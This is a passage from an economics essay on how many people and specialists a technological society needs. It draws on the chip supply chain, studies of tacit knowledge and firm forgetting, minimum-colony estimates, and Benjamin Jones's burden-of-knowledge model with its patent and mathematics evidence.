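Most of these studies concern societies of a few hundred to a few thousand people, with few full-time specialists and no writing. Modern societies can keep know-how more easily. Drawings, recordings and measuring instruments make a skill easier to copy accurately, and measurement also makes it easier to tell whose work is best. In Henrich's model, if better records cut a skill's difficulty from 9 to 7, the number of learners it needs falls from 4,550 to 616. Trade matters even more, because a country that cannot make something can usually buy it, as Iceland buys aircraft.

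Specialisation reduces the protection that a large population gives to technology, because Henrich's condition applies to each skill separately. A population of eight billion doesn't protect a craft that only fifty people are learning, unless some of the others can be recruited to learn it. Ben-Oren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the size of guilds. The number of people in a trade and the difficulty of their work are therefore better guides to whether it will survive than the country's population.

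Unlike a small island, a small trade can recruit from a much larger population. If its wages rise, young people have a reason to join, provided that somebody is left to teach them. The Tasmanians had no larger population to draw on. But the guild model also leaves out a danger, which is that modern trades depend on one another. When one guild in the model forgets a tool, the others carry on as before. In Becker and Murphy's model, every task is essential, so losing one stops production.

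A difficult specialism may be the closest modern equivalent of an isolated island if its few practitioners all work for one or two firms that keep their methods secret. Outsiders cannot copy the best practitioners, and if one firm closes, the field can lose most of the people who could teach it.

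## How many specialists does modern industry need?

The most advanced computer chips depend on several specialisms that exist in only one or two firms. They are therefore a good case for studying how much specialist knowledge modern industry uses, especially as China is now trying to reproduce the rarest of these skills.

### Making a leading-edge chip

Engineers at firms such as Nvidia and Apple use software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches in a chip's circuits. A factory then builds the transistors and their wiring on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, one layer at a time. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and wash part of the coating away. Other machines then etch the surface or add new material to it. The factory repeats this dozens of times, then tests the chips, cuts them apart and packages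 them.

| Stage | Leading firms | Main countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | Japan |
| Light-sensitive coatings | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan |
| Machines that project the finest patterns | ASML | Netherlands |
| Machines that etch, add material and inspect | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
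| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |

The finest chip patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's machines produce it by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb this light, so it must travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Two German firms make key parts of the machines: Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser. Tom's Hardware describes ASML as the world's only supplier of EUV machines. Its newest model costs more than 60 billion yen, according to FACTA's *次の10年もASML「1強」／折れたTSMCとサムスン* (2026) ("ASML on top for another ten years"), and the price made two large chipmakers hesitate to buy it.

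ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives figures of 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 staff. These cover the whole company, which sold 535 machines of all kinds that year, so they overstate the number of direct suppliers behind an EUV machine. They also leave out the suppliers' own suppliers. Counts of parts have the same problem. ASML has often said that an EUV machine has about 100,000 parts, but Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) puts the number in the Trumpf laser alone at 457,329. Presumably ASML counts many modules that it buys as single parts. As with Read's pencil, the number of specialists depends on how far back one counts.

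According to *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* (Sirois, 2026), ASML has already sold all the EUV machines it can make up to the end of 2028. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) says customers are keen to place orders for 2030. Yet ASML can raise output only gradually, partly because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. Spending more does not quickly increase the number of people who can make the machines' mirrors.

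A small market could also explain the monopoly. Only about five companies buy EUV machines, so a second manufacturer might never recover the cost of developing one. This would be Smith's limit, the extent of the market, even in a world of eight billion people. China is a better test of whether scarce know-how is the reason. Export controls prevent its chipmakers from buying EUV machines, so a Chinese manufacturer would have a large market to itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. In October 2026 Sirois still judged that Chinese competitors were not eroding ASML's monopoly. China has many potential specialists among its 1.4 billion people, but few who have already built such a machine.

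### Measuring know-how from exports

Nobody can directly count the skills needed to make a chip. In *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009) tried to infer the capabilities of whole countries from their exports. They reasoned that a country needs many capabilities to export many products, and that a product probably needs many capabilities if few countries export it.

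The calculation starts by listing which countries export which products in substantial amounts. Each country's starting score is the number of products it exports, and each product's is the number of countries that export it. Then come repeated rounds of averaging:

country's new score = average of its products' previous scores

product's new score = average of its exporters' previous scores.

Suppose that countries A and B export chips, while A, C and D export shirts.

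| Country | Exports | Starting score | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | chips and shirts | 2 | 2.5 | 1.42 |
| B | chips | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| C | shirts | 1 | 3 | 1.33 |
| D | shirts | 1 | 3 | 1.33 |

B and C start equal because each exports one product. Round 1 shows that B's product is rarer, because it has two exporters and C's has three. In round 2, the countries that export B's product export an average of 1.5 products each, compared with 1.33 for C's. The method therefore ranks B above C.

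Hidalgo and Hausmann found that countries with higher complexity tend to have higher incomes, and that countries that were poor for their level of complexity tended to grow faster afterwards. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* (2015) reports that the index predicts growth better than measures of institutions or education quality. But good forecasts do not prove that complexity causes growth, since something else, such as experienced managers, could produce both.

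Country A exports everything that B does and shirts as well, yet it scores lower in round 2 because shirts, an easy product, lower its average. *The Impact of Services on Economic Complexity* (2016) traces this to the method's assumption that a country has only as many capabilities as its average export requires. A rival measure, fitness, adds up the complexity of a country's products, so an extra product can never lower its score.

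Another difficulty is that scores from odd and even rounds measure different things. In the example, 2.5 is a number of countries and 1.42 is a number of products. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* points out that after many rounds all the scores converge on the same number. Hidalgo and Hausmann used at most 19 rounds, and later versions of the index use matrix algebra to recover the ranking from the shrinking differences between scores.

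The export data may matter more than the mathematics. They usually cover goods but not services, so the index doesn't count the skill of a country that designs chips and licenses the designs abroad. It does count phones exported by a country that assembles them from imported chips, so it can attribute know-how to the wrong country.

The index also doesn't measure how many specialists a product needs. To address that, Hidalgo uses the personbyte, the most that one person can know, and in his 2015 book *Why Information Grows* he adds the "firmbyte", the most that one firm can hold. A product that needs more than a firmbyte takes a network of firms. ASML fits the idea well, since even with 44,000 staff it buys its mirrors from Zeiss. But a firm may also buy parts because a supplier makes them more cheaply. Nobody has measured the size of a personbyte or a firmbyte.

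### Copying a laser

If written instructions were enough, ASML's rivals could learn much of what they need from patents and journals. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied whether scientists could learn to build a far simpler device, the TEA laser, from written sources. A Canadian defence laboratory announced this gas laser early in 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The equipment cost at most £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

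Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. People twice tried to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

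Competition explains part of this. Some early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first, and one of the Canadians said that a published article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

Even a scientist who wanted to help might not know which details mattered. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave the example of a large, heavy capacitor. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. Those who had only the circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, and the longer lead stopped the laser from working. Scientists could also worry about details that did not matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine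 them very precisely, which proved too difficult. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory built one that used lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

The rule about the capacitor had not been written down, but it fits in one sentence. By 1974 a much fuller article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although one American laboratory still began by telephoning the people who wrote it. Skilled people can also rediscover a good deal. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Collins's study is good evidence that instructions often fail without an experienced person to ask, but it does not show that the knowledge could never be written in a manual.

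Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating (Collins, 2001). Collins concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge caused at least some of this delay.

### Firms forget

Know-how can also fade in the firm that developed it. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Lanier Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner of the 1970s. Aircraft manufacturers normally need less labour per plane as they gain experience, and economists had usually assumed that this experience lasts. At Lockheed, labour per plane rose again after production fell. Benkard estimated that the firm lost about 4% of its experience each month, or nearly 40% a year. Only some of its experience carried over when it began building a new version of the plane.

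On that estimate, a firm's experience depends on how fast it is producing now, as well as on how much it has ever produced. If E is its experience, measured in planes, and q is the number of planes it builds each month, then

E next month = 0.96 · E + q.

Experience stops changing when the monthly loss, 0.04E, equals monthly output, q, so E = 25q. A firm that builds ten planes a month levels off at experience equivalent to 250 planes, while one that builds two a year levels off at about four, however long it stays in business.

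If each doubling of experience cuts labour per plane by 20%, the smaller firm, which is almost six doublings behind the larger one, needs nearly four times as much labour per plane. A small country may therefore be able to make airliners, but at a very high cost.

This evidence comes from one product, and the rate of forgetting probably varies a great deal. Building airliners takes manual skill that is hard to acquire, and Lockheed's production rose and fell sharply. A highly automated plant may lose less knowledge when its workers leave, though it still needs people who can repair the machines.

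### How small could a modern society be?

Charles Stross's range of 100 million to one billion people came from an argument against space colonies, and Farrell linked his question to Tasmania. Stross reached his figure by adding up specialisms. He thought civil aviation alone might need half a million people, and Equitable Growth quotes his guess that designing and building a space suit takes hundreds, if not thousands.

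On Crooked Timber, the economist John Quiggin argued that the industrial countries of the OECD made nearly everything they needed, apart from some raw materials, and had fewer than one billion people in total until 1980. He also made an estimate from the United States, which has about 400 million people and where trade accounts for only about a fifth of output. He added 100 million people abroad to make its imports and another 100 million to supply those workers, for a total of 600 million.

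Both of Quiggin's figures are upper bounds on the population needed, since neither population was trying to be small. The American figure is weaker because it measures imports by price. EUV machines are a tiny share of world output, but American chipmakers could not replace them with other goods of the same value. The OECD figure avoids this problem because it covers a group of countries that made the technology of 1980, though not today's technology.

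The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for Marginal Revolution, casually estimated that if the world had only one billion people, mostly from rich countries, they would be about 15% poorer than they are now. On this view, if the population shrank, people would lose some income long before they lost their technology.

Estimates for Mars are much lower. Elon Musk wrote that a self-sustaining city there would need at least one million people (Fortune, 2017). *How To Industrialize Mars* (Handmer, 2018) also puts the number above a million, for a city that makes its own computers and rockets. Casey Handmer, a physicist who calls himself an enthusiast and not an authority, notes that Cuba, with 11 million people, still has to import or recycle nearly all its advanced industrial products. He expects Mars to do better partly because he assumes enormous gains in output per person. Without those gains,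 his figure would be far too low.

Salotti calculated a minimum of only 110 settlers, using the working-hours model described earlier. One settler alone would need 5,640 hours per Martian year to produce metal, more than the 5,152 hours that Salotti allows each person for all work. But 110 settlers can share the same furnaces, so he divides the time by 110^0.6, or about 17, which leaves each of them about 336 hours of metalwork.

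Salotti's settlers live under one dome, grow food in greenhouses and have no computers or robots, but they still make solar cells and space suits. Stross thinks a suit alone takes hundreds of people. The two disagree partly because Salotti imagines a much simpler suit, made from local materials. More importantly, Salotti's model doesn't limit how much a settler can know. He counts the hours needed to make a solar cell and assumes that someone among the 110 knows how.

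The figure of 110 is also less exact than it looks. Putting Salotti's published hours and sharing factors into his formula gives about 250 settlers. He also appears to have based working time on the 41.7% of the day that settlers spend sleeping, eating and washing, instead of the remaining 58.3%. Correcting this brings the minimum down to a little over 90.

Even lower estimates are for survival rather than industry. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a simulation in which 22 settlers were enough to keep a Mars colony at ten or more people for 28 years. Salotti cites a study that found a crew of 98 could survive for many generations in space. *Mars Colonization* reports astronomer Chris Impey's estimate that a colony would need at least 5,000 people to survive in the long term.

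| Estimate | People | What they have to do | What could raise the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars simulation | 22 | Keep a small colony going for 28 years | Making their own equipment |
| Salotti | 110 | Survive on Mars with simple industry | A limit on what each settler can know |
| Impey | 5,000 | Survive as a population | Making advanced goods |
| Musk and Handmer | 1 million or more | Run a self-sufficient Mars city | Smaller gains in output per person |
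| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Maintain the technology of 2010 | More complex technology |
| Quiggin | 600 million to 1 billion | Run a modern industrial economy | Irreplaceable imports |

The estimates differ so widely mainly because each is for a different task. Nobody has calculated any of them from a full list of the necessary specialisms. Stross comes closest, but his figures for individual trades are guesses.

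### Would a simpler technology need fewer people?

Much of today's specialisation provides variety. If fifty teams of engineers each design a different family car, the world has fifty times as many car designers as it would need if everyone drove the same model. Some of this duplication is useful, because competing teams learn from one another and knowledge survives if one team closes. But a society that accepted a few standard models could manage with far fewer specialists.

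Other specialisation makes goods better or cheaper. Stross notes that making cars, phones and airliners safer, more economical and more luxurious has also made them harder to build, and that ordinary mechanics can no longer repair much of what they once could. In the early nineteenth century, a sailing ship's crew could maintain the whole ship with the tools and skills on board. People content with less refined machines might recover some of that independence.

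Chips show how much this could save. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using methods similar to those of the 1970s. He bought his silicon and chemicals, and much of his equipment was second-hand, but one person could learn every step done inside the factory, at least for a chip of that kind. Such chips could control machinery and telephone exchanges, though they could not run a modern AI model.

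A small society would also struggle to pay for the latest chips, even if it had all the necessary specialists. A leading-edge factory costs roughly 20 billion dollars, which is 20 dollars each for a billion people and 20,000 dollars each for a million. The smaller society would probably choose older chips, which take fewer experts to make.

The argument for simpler technology is convincing up to a point, but it applies better to a society designed to be small than to an existing one that shrinks. Stross objects that a society relying on just-in-time deliveries and thousands of narrow trades cannot easily simplify itself. Going back to the machines of 1975 would also mean relearning how to make them, since firms lose skills they stop using and many of the people who had them have retired.

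One reader, commenting below Quiggin's article, goes much further and guesses that with the right automation and small-scale factories, 500,000 to one million people could support an advanced civilisation. The machines would have to do the work of many specialists, and the small population would have to be able to repair and replace them.

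## Does the growth of knowledge force researchers to narrow?

People who want to improve a technology must first learn much of what others already know about it. Isaac Newton credited his discoveries to standing on the shoulders of giants. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), the American economist Benjamin Jones writes that anyone who wants to stand there "must first climb up their backs", and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows. He calls this growing difficulty the *burden of knowledge*.

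As knowledge grows, inventors can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years for inventing, or they can learn a narrower part of their field and rely on colleagues who know the rest. The microprocessor, for example, needed several specialists. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and Michael Malone, whose history of the microprocessor Jones quotes, thought Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

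### A model of what inventors learn

Jones pictures the knowledge behind each field of invention as a circle. Aircraft, for example, draw on fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science, which lie at different points around their circle. An inventor chooses a field and then chooses b, the share of its circle to learn. The field's depth, D, is the amount there is to learn around the whole circle. The inventor therefore learns an amount b · D, and this education costs

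(b · D)^ε,

where ε (epsilon) measures how steeply the cost rises as people learn more.

Breadth is worth paying for because people who know more facts and methods can combine them in more ways, and so have more ideas. An inventor's lifetime earnings from ideas are G · b^β. Here β (beta) measures how much breadth helps, and G stands for everything else that affects earnings in the field, such as how promising it is and how many rivals work in it. The inventor chooses the b that gives the largest value of

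G · b^β − (b · D)^ε.

At the best choice of breadth b, a small increase in b adds as much to the cost of education as to earnings. A 1% increase in b raises earnings by about β% and the cost by about ε%, so these amounts are equal when the cost is a share β/ε of earnings. This share is the same in every field, however deep. The model requires ε to be larger than β, since otherwise learning more would always be worthwhile.

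Suppose that β is 1 and ε is 2, so that inventors spend half of their earnings on education. People can instead choose ordinary work, which pays 100 over a lifetime, so inventors must also have 100 left after paying for education. They therefore earn 200, spend 100 on education and learn √100 = 10 units of knowledge. The table gives the results for three fields.

| Depth of the field (D) | Knowledge each inventor learns | Share of the circle (b) | Team needed to cover the circle | G |
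|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | all of it | 1 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 | a half | 2 | 400 |
| 40 | 10 | a quarter | 4 | 800 |

The last column shows why inventors in every field study the same amount. If G were 200 in the field of depth 20, its inventors would learn only a quarter of the circle, earn 50 and spend 25 on education. That would leave them with 25, so new inventors would go elsewhere. As the field emptied, those who remained would duplicate less of one another's work, and G would rise to 400. Deep fields therefore attract fewer people for a given level of opportunity, but each of them studies as much as anyone else. Depth instead affects inventors' breadth and the size of their teams.

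Depth and incomes both grow over time. Suppose the economy becomes sixteen times as productive, so that inventors spend 1,600 on education instead of 100 and learn 40 units instead of 10. If the field of depth 20 becomes eight times as deep, growing from 20 units to 160, each inventor knows a quarter of it instead of half, and teams grow from two people to four. If the depth only doubled, to 40, one person could learn everything. Longer study therefore goes with narrower expertise only when depth grows faster than the amount people learn.

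The burden also slows economic growth. In the long run, productivity in the model grows at the rate

g = n · (1 − σ) / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)).

Here n is the growth rate of the population, and σ (sigma) measures how much inventors duplicate one another's work. The sign of χ (chi) shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. δ (delta) measures how fast depth grows with productivity, and in the example it is 0.75, because 16^0.75 = 8. If the population grows by 2% a year, σ is 0.5 and χ is 0, productivity grows by 0.8% a year. If depth grew no faster than the amount people learn, productivity would grow by 1% a year.

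Jones concludes that longer study combined with narrower expertise is hard to explain unless the burden of knowledge is growing. But his model assumes that teams take no time or money to form and run. In Becker and Murphy's model, people specialise more when coordination gets easier, even if there is nothing new to learn. So researchers could have narrowed because telephones, email and cheap flights made it easier to work with colleagues, while rising incomes paid for longer study.

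### What patents show

Jones looked for these patterns in 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999.

| Measure | What it stands for | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors named on each patent | Teamwork | From 1.73 to 2.33 between 1975 and 1999 |
| Age at first patent | Length of education | Up 0.66 years a decade from 1985 |
| Chance that an inventor working alone changes field between patents | Breadth | Down about 6% a decade from 1975 to 1993 |

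The growth in team size is the best supported of these findings. It appears in all 36 technologies that Jones compared, and among both foreign and American inventors. Drug patents named an average of 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices named 1.41.

Patent records do not give dates of birth, so Jones matched inventors' names and postcodes with a public-records website and found ages for about 56,000 people, or 7.5% of American inventors. Only inventors who had not yet signed over their rights gave a postcode, so people who had worked independently are overrepresented. His data also had no patents from before 1975, so to avoid mistaking an experienced inventor's later patent for a first one, he counted only people who first appeared in it after 1985, aged 25 to 35.

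This age limit matters for the claim that people study equally long in every field. In 31 of the 36 technologies, the average age at first patent was about 29, which fits the model very well. But everyone in that comparison was between 23 and 33, so the averages could not have differed much. If most inventors in one field first patented at 36, the data would exclude them. Jones found similar results with other age limits, but any ten-year window has the same problem. The limit probably also makes the upward trend in age look smaller than it was.

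To measure breadth, Jones checked whether an inventor's successive patents fell in the same one of the patent office's 414 classes. He used only patents with a single inventor, because a member of a team may appear in a new class thanks to a colleague who knows it. On average 53.5% of these inventors changed class, and the figure fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year. About half were still changing class in 1993, so the "death" in Jones's title is an exaggeration. The mix of inventors working alone also changed as teams became more common. If broad inventors were the most likely to join teams, those who still worked alone would look narrower even if no individual had narrowed.

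Jones also compared deeper and shallower areas of knowledge. He measured depth by the size of a patent's citation tree, which includes the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. A patent with a tree one standard deviation larger than average had about 0.15 more inventors, and inventors working alone were less likely to leave areas with large trees. Inventors in these areas were at most 0.1 years older at their first patent. These results agree with the model, although the trees leave out knowledge in journals and textbooks.

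The theory fits less well with the difference in team growth between organisations and independent inventors. Teams grew by about 0.4 inventors a decade on patents that belonged to American companies and other private organisations, but by only 0.05 on patents whose inventors still held the rights. Independent inventors may choose problems that one person can solve, or they may be unable to pay colleagues. Either way, growing knowledge did not affect all teams equally, and team growth seems to have depended a good deal on organisations.

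### Are great discoveries coming later?

In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2005) had already found a similar delay among Nobel Prize winners and inventors listed in almanacs of technology. Their average age when they made their discoveries rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

The population was also getting older, which could have produced the same trend. If there are more 50-year-old scientists and fewer 25-year-olds, more discoveries will come from 50-year-olds even if productivity at each age stays the same. Jones therefore estimated how productive people were at each age, allowing for the ageing of the population. He found that great innovators started producing important work at about 23 at the beginning of the century and at about 31 by the end. They did not make up for the later start by being more productive after middle age.

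As a further check, Jones looked at athletes, who do not have a growing body of knowledge to learn. The ages of baseball's most valuable players and of record-breakers in track and field did not rise. Jones recognised that this is weak evidence, because nobody in his data achieved either distinction after the age of 40, so an increase in the number of older people would hardly affect these ages.

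A critical review, *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026), accepts that the burden of knowledge explains part of the trend, but questions whether Jones measured the right thing, whether something else caused the delay, and whether the finding applies more widely. The patent data help answer the last doubt because they cover thousands of ordinary inventors, whose age at first patent rose at a rate of 6.6 years a century.

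The cause of these delays is harder to establish. The age at which Nobel winners finished their doctorates also rose by about four years over a century. They may have needed the time to learn more, but universities may also have kept students longer because they were useful in the laboratory or because there were too few permanent jobs. Committees that prefer to fund established scientists could have delayed careers too. Age at first patent rose in every category of patent owner, including inventors who still held the rights themselves, so academic funders' preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But many inventors who work outside universities trained in them, and age alone can't show how much of their training was necessary.

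### Soviet mathematics after 1990

A better test would increase knowledge in some fields and not in others, while leaving everything else alone. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to this for mathematics. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted travel, foreign publication and contact with foreigners. After 1990 their results reached the West within a few years. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* that a Soviet colleague could help him with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

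Soviet mathematicians had been much stronger in some subfields than in others. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, compared the three subfields where the Soviet share of papers had been highest, including Fourier analysis and partial differential equations, with the three where it had been lowest, including geometry. They excluded every paper with a Soviet author, so the comparison covers what other mathematicians did with the new knowledge.

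| Subfields | Authors per paper, 1970–1990 | Authors per paper, after 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematicians strongest | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet mathematicians weakest | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew by about 8% more where there was more new knowledge (1.33 / 1.23 = 1.08). The gap between the two groups had been stable for twenty years and began to widen only after 1990. Papers in the Soviet-strong subfields also began to cite more Soviet work, and larger teams accounted for most of the increase.

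Mathematicians in the Soviet-strong subfields also narrowed. The number of topics they published on over five years fell by about 7% relative to the other group. But when Agrawal and colleagues followed the same people over time, the fall was only about 1%, so most of the narrowing came from changes in who was publishing. Among mathematicians five years into their careers, the number of topics fell by about 6% relative to the other group. This fits Jones's model, in which people choose their breadth once, at the start of their careers.

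New competition is the main rival explanation. Borjas and Doran found that Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States reduced the output of Americans working on similar problems. Under pressure to publish, the Americans might have shared projects to spread the risk of failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at journals in Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians had moved. Teams there had also grown by about 7% more in the subfields where Soviet mathematics was strong. In the published version of the study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis add that the effect did not depend on how many Soviet scholars lived in a country. Mathematicians everywhere compete for some of the same jobs, so these findings do not rule out competition, but they make the growth of knowledge the more likely cause.

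The result has other limits. The gap in team size took about eight years to become statistically significant. That delay is plausible if a new generation had to learn the material, but other things could also have changed in that time. When Agrawal and colleagues ranked all 33 subfields by Soviet strength instead of comparing the extremes, the estimated effect was small and they could not distinguish it from chance. Mathematicians may also cope better with a gradual increase in knowledge than with a sudden one.

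The new knowledge explains roughly 8 of the 33 percentage points of team growth in the Soviet-strong subfields, or 24%. Agrawal and colleagues declined to treat this as a minimum because it rests on several assumptions. It is also hard to apply to other sciences, because mathematicians need little equipment, whereas physicists also work together to share particle accelerators. Even in mathematics, teams grew by 23% in the subfields where Soviet work mattered least. Easier communication, ordinary growth in knowledge and a greater readiness to name helpers as authors could all have contributed.

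### Scientific papers since 2010

The patent data end in 1999. To study more recent science, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, drew 500 articles a year from each of six fields between 2010 and 2025. After they removed retracted papers and items that were not research, 47,959 articles remained. They estimated that teams grew by 37.3% between 2010 and 2022. In engineering, the average paper had 2.3 authors in the early 2010s and 4 in 2023–2025.

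Papers also became narrower. A public database, OpenAlex, assigns each paper up to three topics. Nee and colleagues set the distance between two topics at 1/3 if they share a subfield, 2/3 if they share only a field and 1 if they belong to different fields. A paper's breadth is the average distance between two topics picked at random from it, allowing the same topic to come up twice. For example, a paper with three equally important topics, two from one subfield and one from another field, has a breadth of

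2/9 × (1/3 + 1 + 1) = 0.52.

Average breadth fell by only 0.0144 between 2010 and 2022, about as much as if one paper in five had one pair of topics a step closer together. Computer science hardly changed, and papers in the arts and humanities became slightly broader. When Nee and colleagues treated each of the six fields as a single observation, they could not distinguish the narrowing from chance.

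It is harder to tell whether individual scientists narrowed. Nee and colleagues picked one author from each paper in a sample and measured the breadth of that person's publications over the previous five years. Breadth rose by 0.019 between 2010–2014 and 2019–2022, a change that could easily be due to chance. This seems at first to contradict Jones's model, in which members of teams that are 37% larger each cover about 27% less of the circle (1 / 1.373 = 0.73).

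But the measure gives scientists credit for topics that only their co-authors may understand, so a scientist in a larger team may appear on more varied papers without knowing more. Jones studied inventors who worked alone to avoid this problem. Scientists could also cover as many topics as before while total knowledge grew, and their share of it would still fall. The flat result therefore does little to settle whether people are narrowing. The growth of teams does not settle it either, because it has too many possible causes.

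Generative AI came into wide use after 2022 and might have allowed scientists to work more broadly. Nee and colleagues used trends from earlier years to forecast the breadth of papers in 2023–2025, then compared the forecast with the papers published. Papers were narrower than forecast in four fields and broader in two, but the average difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Subfields that had already done more AI research changed no differently from the others. This is only weak evidence about AI, because the study did not observe which scientists used it, and many papers published in 2023 had probably been under way for some time.

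### Is research becoming less productive?

If researchers take longer to train and know less of their field, each of them should produce less. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and found that this productivity has fallen in many industries, products and firms. Chipmakers have doubled the density of their chips at a fairly steady rate, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 45 years, research effort therefore doubled roughly every eleven years.

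This fits the burden of knowledge, but also other explanations. The easiest discoveries may have come first, so even a perfectly trained researcher would find less today. Benjamin Jones points out that this would affect economic growth in much the same way as the burden. In his formula, a χ of −0.25 with no growing burden gives the same 0.8% a year as the earlier example. Figures for total research effort and growth are therefore not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

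The measure also counts every doubling equally, whether from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 or from ten billion to twenty billion, so falling productivity partly reflects how ambitious the target is.

More recent work disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms now get more patents for a given amount of research. Patents are still associated with growth in output per worker, but firms with the same level of patenting grow more slowly than before. On this view, the difficulty lies in turning ideas into growth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas have become harder to sell.

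This is a problem for Benjamin Jones, who cited older studies showing a fall in patents per research worker as a sign of the burden of knowledge. One reply is that firms may now take out several patents where they once took out one. But the 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which followed American firms over 46 years, found little evidence that high-quality patenting had declined across firms. The burden could still be growing if better tools offset it, since his model allows researchers to narrow while technological opportunities improve. Falling research productivity is poor evidence for the burden because the fall is disputed and could have several causes. The changes in the areas of mathematics where Soviet researchers were strong are much better evidence.

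### Can the burden shrink?

Jones's model assumes that depth grows as technology advances, but a new theory sometimes frees people from having to learn an old one. Medieval astronomers had to master Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles. After Copernicus put the sun at the centre and Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, students could learn the planets' paths with far less work. If a similar discovery cut a field's depth from 40 units to 10, each inventor in the first table could learn all of it.

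Jones accepts that scientific revolutions could ease the burden of knowledge by replacing old theories, but it is less clear how often they do. Copernicus and Kepler had to understand the old astronomy to replace it, so only later generations could skip it. Many new theories also add to old ones without replacing them. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, because it works well for most purposes and is easier to learn first.

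The model also implies that if simplification had kept up with discovery, people who studied for longer would have become broader. American inventors between 1975 and 1999 seem to have studied for longer and become narrower, though both measures are imperfect. Simplification may have been common in that period, but it does not seem to have kept up.

Tools can also reduce what researchers must learn. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. But someone in the laboratory may have to spend years learning to prepare samples and interpret the images, so a new instrument may add a specialist to the team even though the other members do not have to learn how it works.

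Better teaching would help even in fields whose theories have not become simpler. Jones suggests that teachers' pay and course design could affect how quickly young people reach the frontier of knowledge, but he thinks there is probably a physiological limit to how fast anyone can learn.

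## What does narrow expertise cost, and when does breadth win?

Jones treats narrow expertise as something researchers accept in order to keep up. Adam Smith thought narrow work could also harm the people who do it. In *Education of Workers*, an excerpt from Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, he argued that people's jobs shape their minds. A man who spends his life on a few simple operations never meets a problem he has to think through, so he loses the habit of thinking and becomes, in Smith's view, as "stupid and ignorant" as a person can be. He also cannot judge "the great and extensive interests of his country".

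Smith contrasted this man with hunters and shepherds, who do many kinds of work and must constantly solve problems. Each of them knows a fair amount and hardly anyone knows a great deal, but that is enough to run a simple society and judge its chiefs.

Smith's remedy was public schooling. He wanted every parish to have a small school that even a labourer could afford, where children would learn to read, write and do accounts, and would study some geometry and mechanics instead of "a little smattering of Latin". The public would pay only part of the teacher's salary, because a teacher who did not depend on fees would soon neglect the work. People would have to pass an examination before setting up a trade in a town. He thought free countries needed this most, because the safety of their governments depends on what the people think of them.

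Smith's warning is about simple work more than narrow work. He thought the complicated occupations of richer people kept their minds active, so his warning would hardly apply to a surgeon who operates only on jaws. His only evidence about workers' minds was his own impressions. If Jackson is right that modern jobs have gained tasks, fewer people now do the kind of work Smith warned about.

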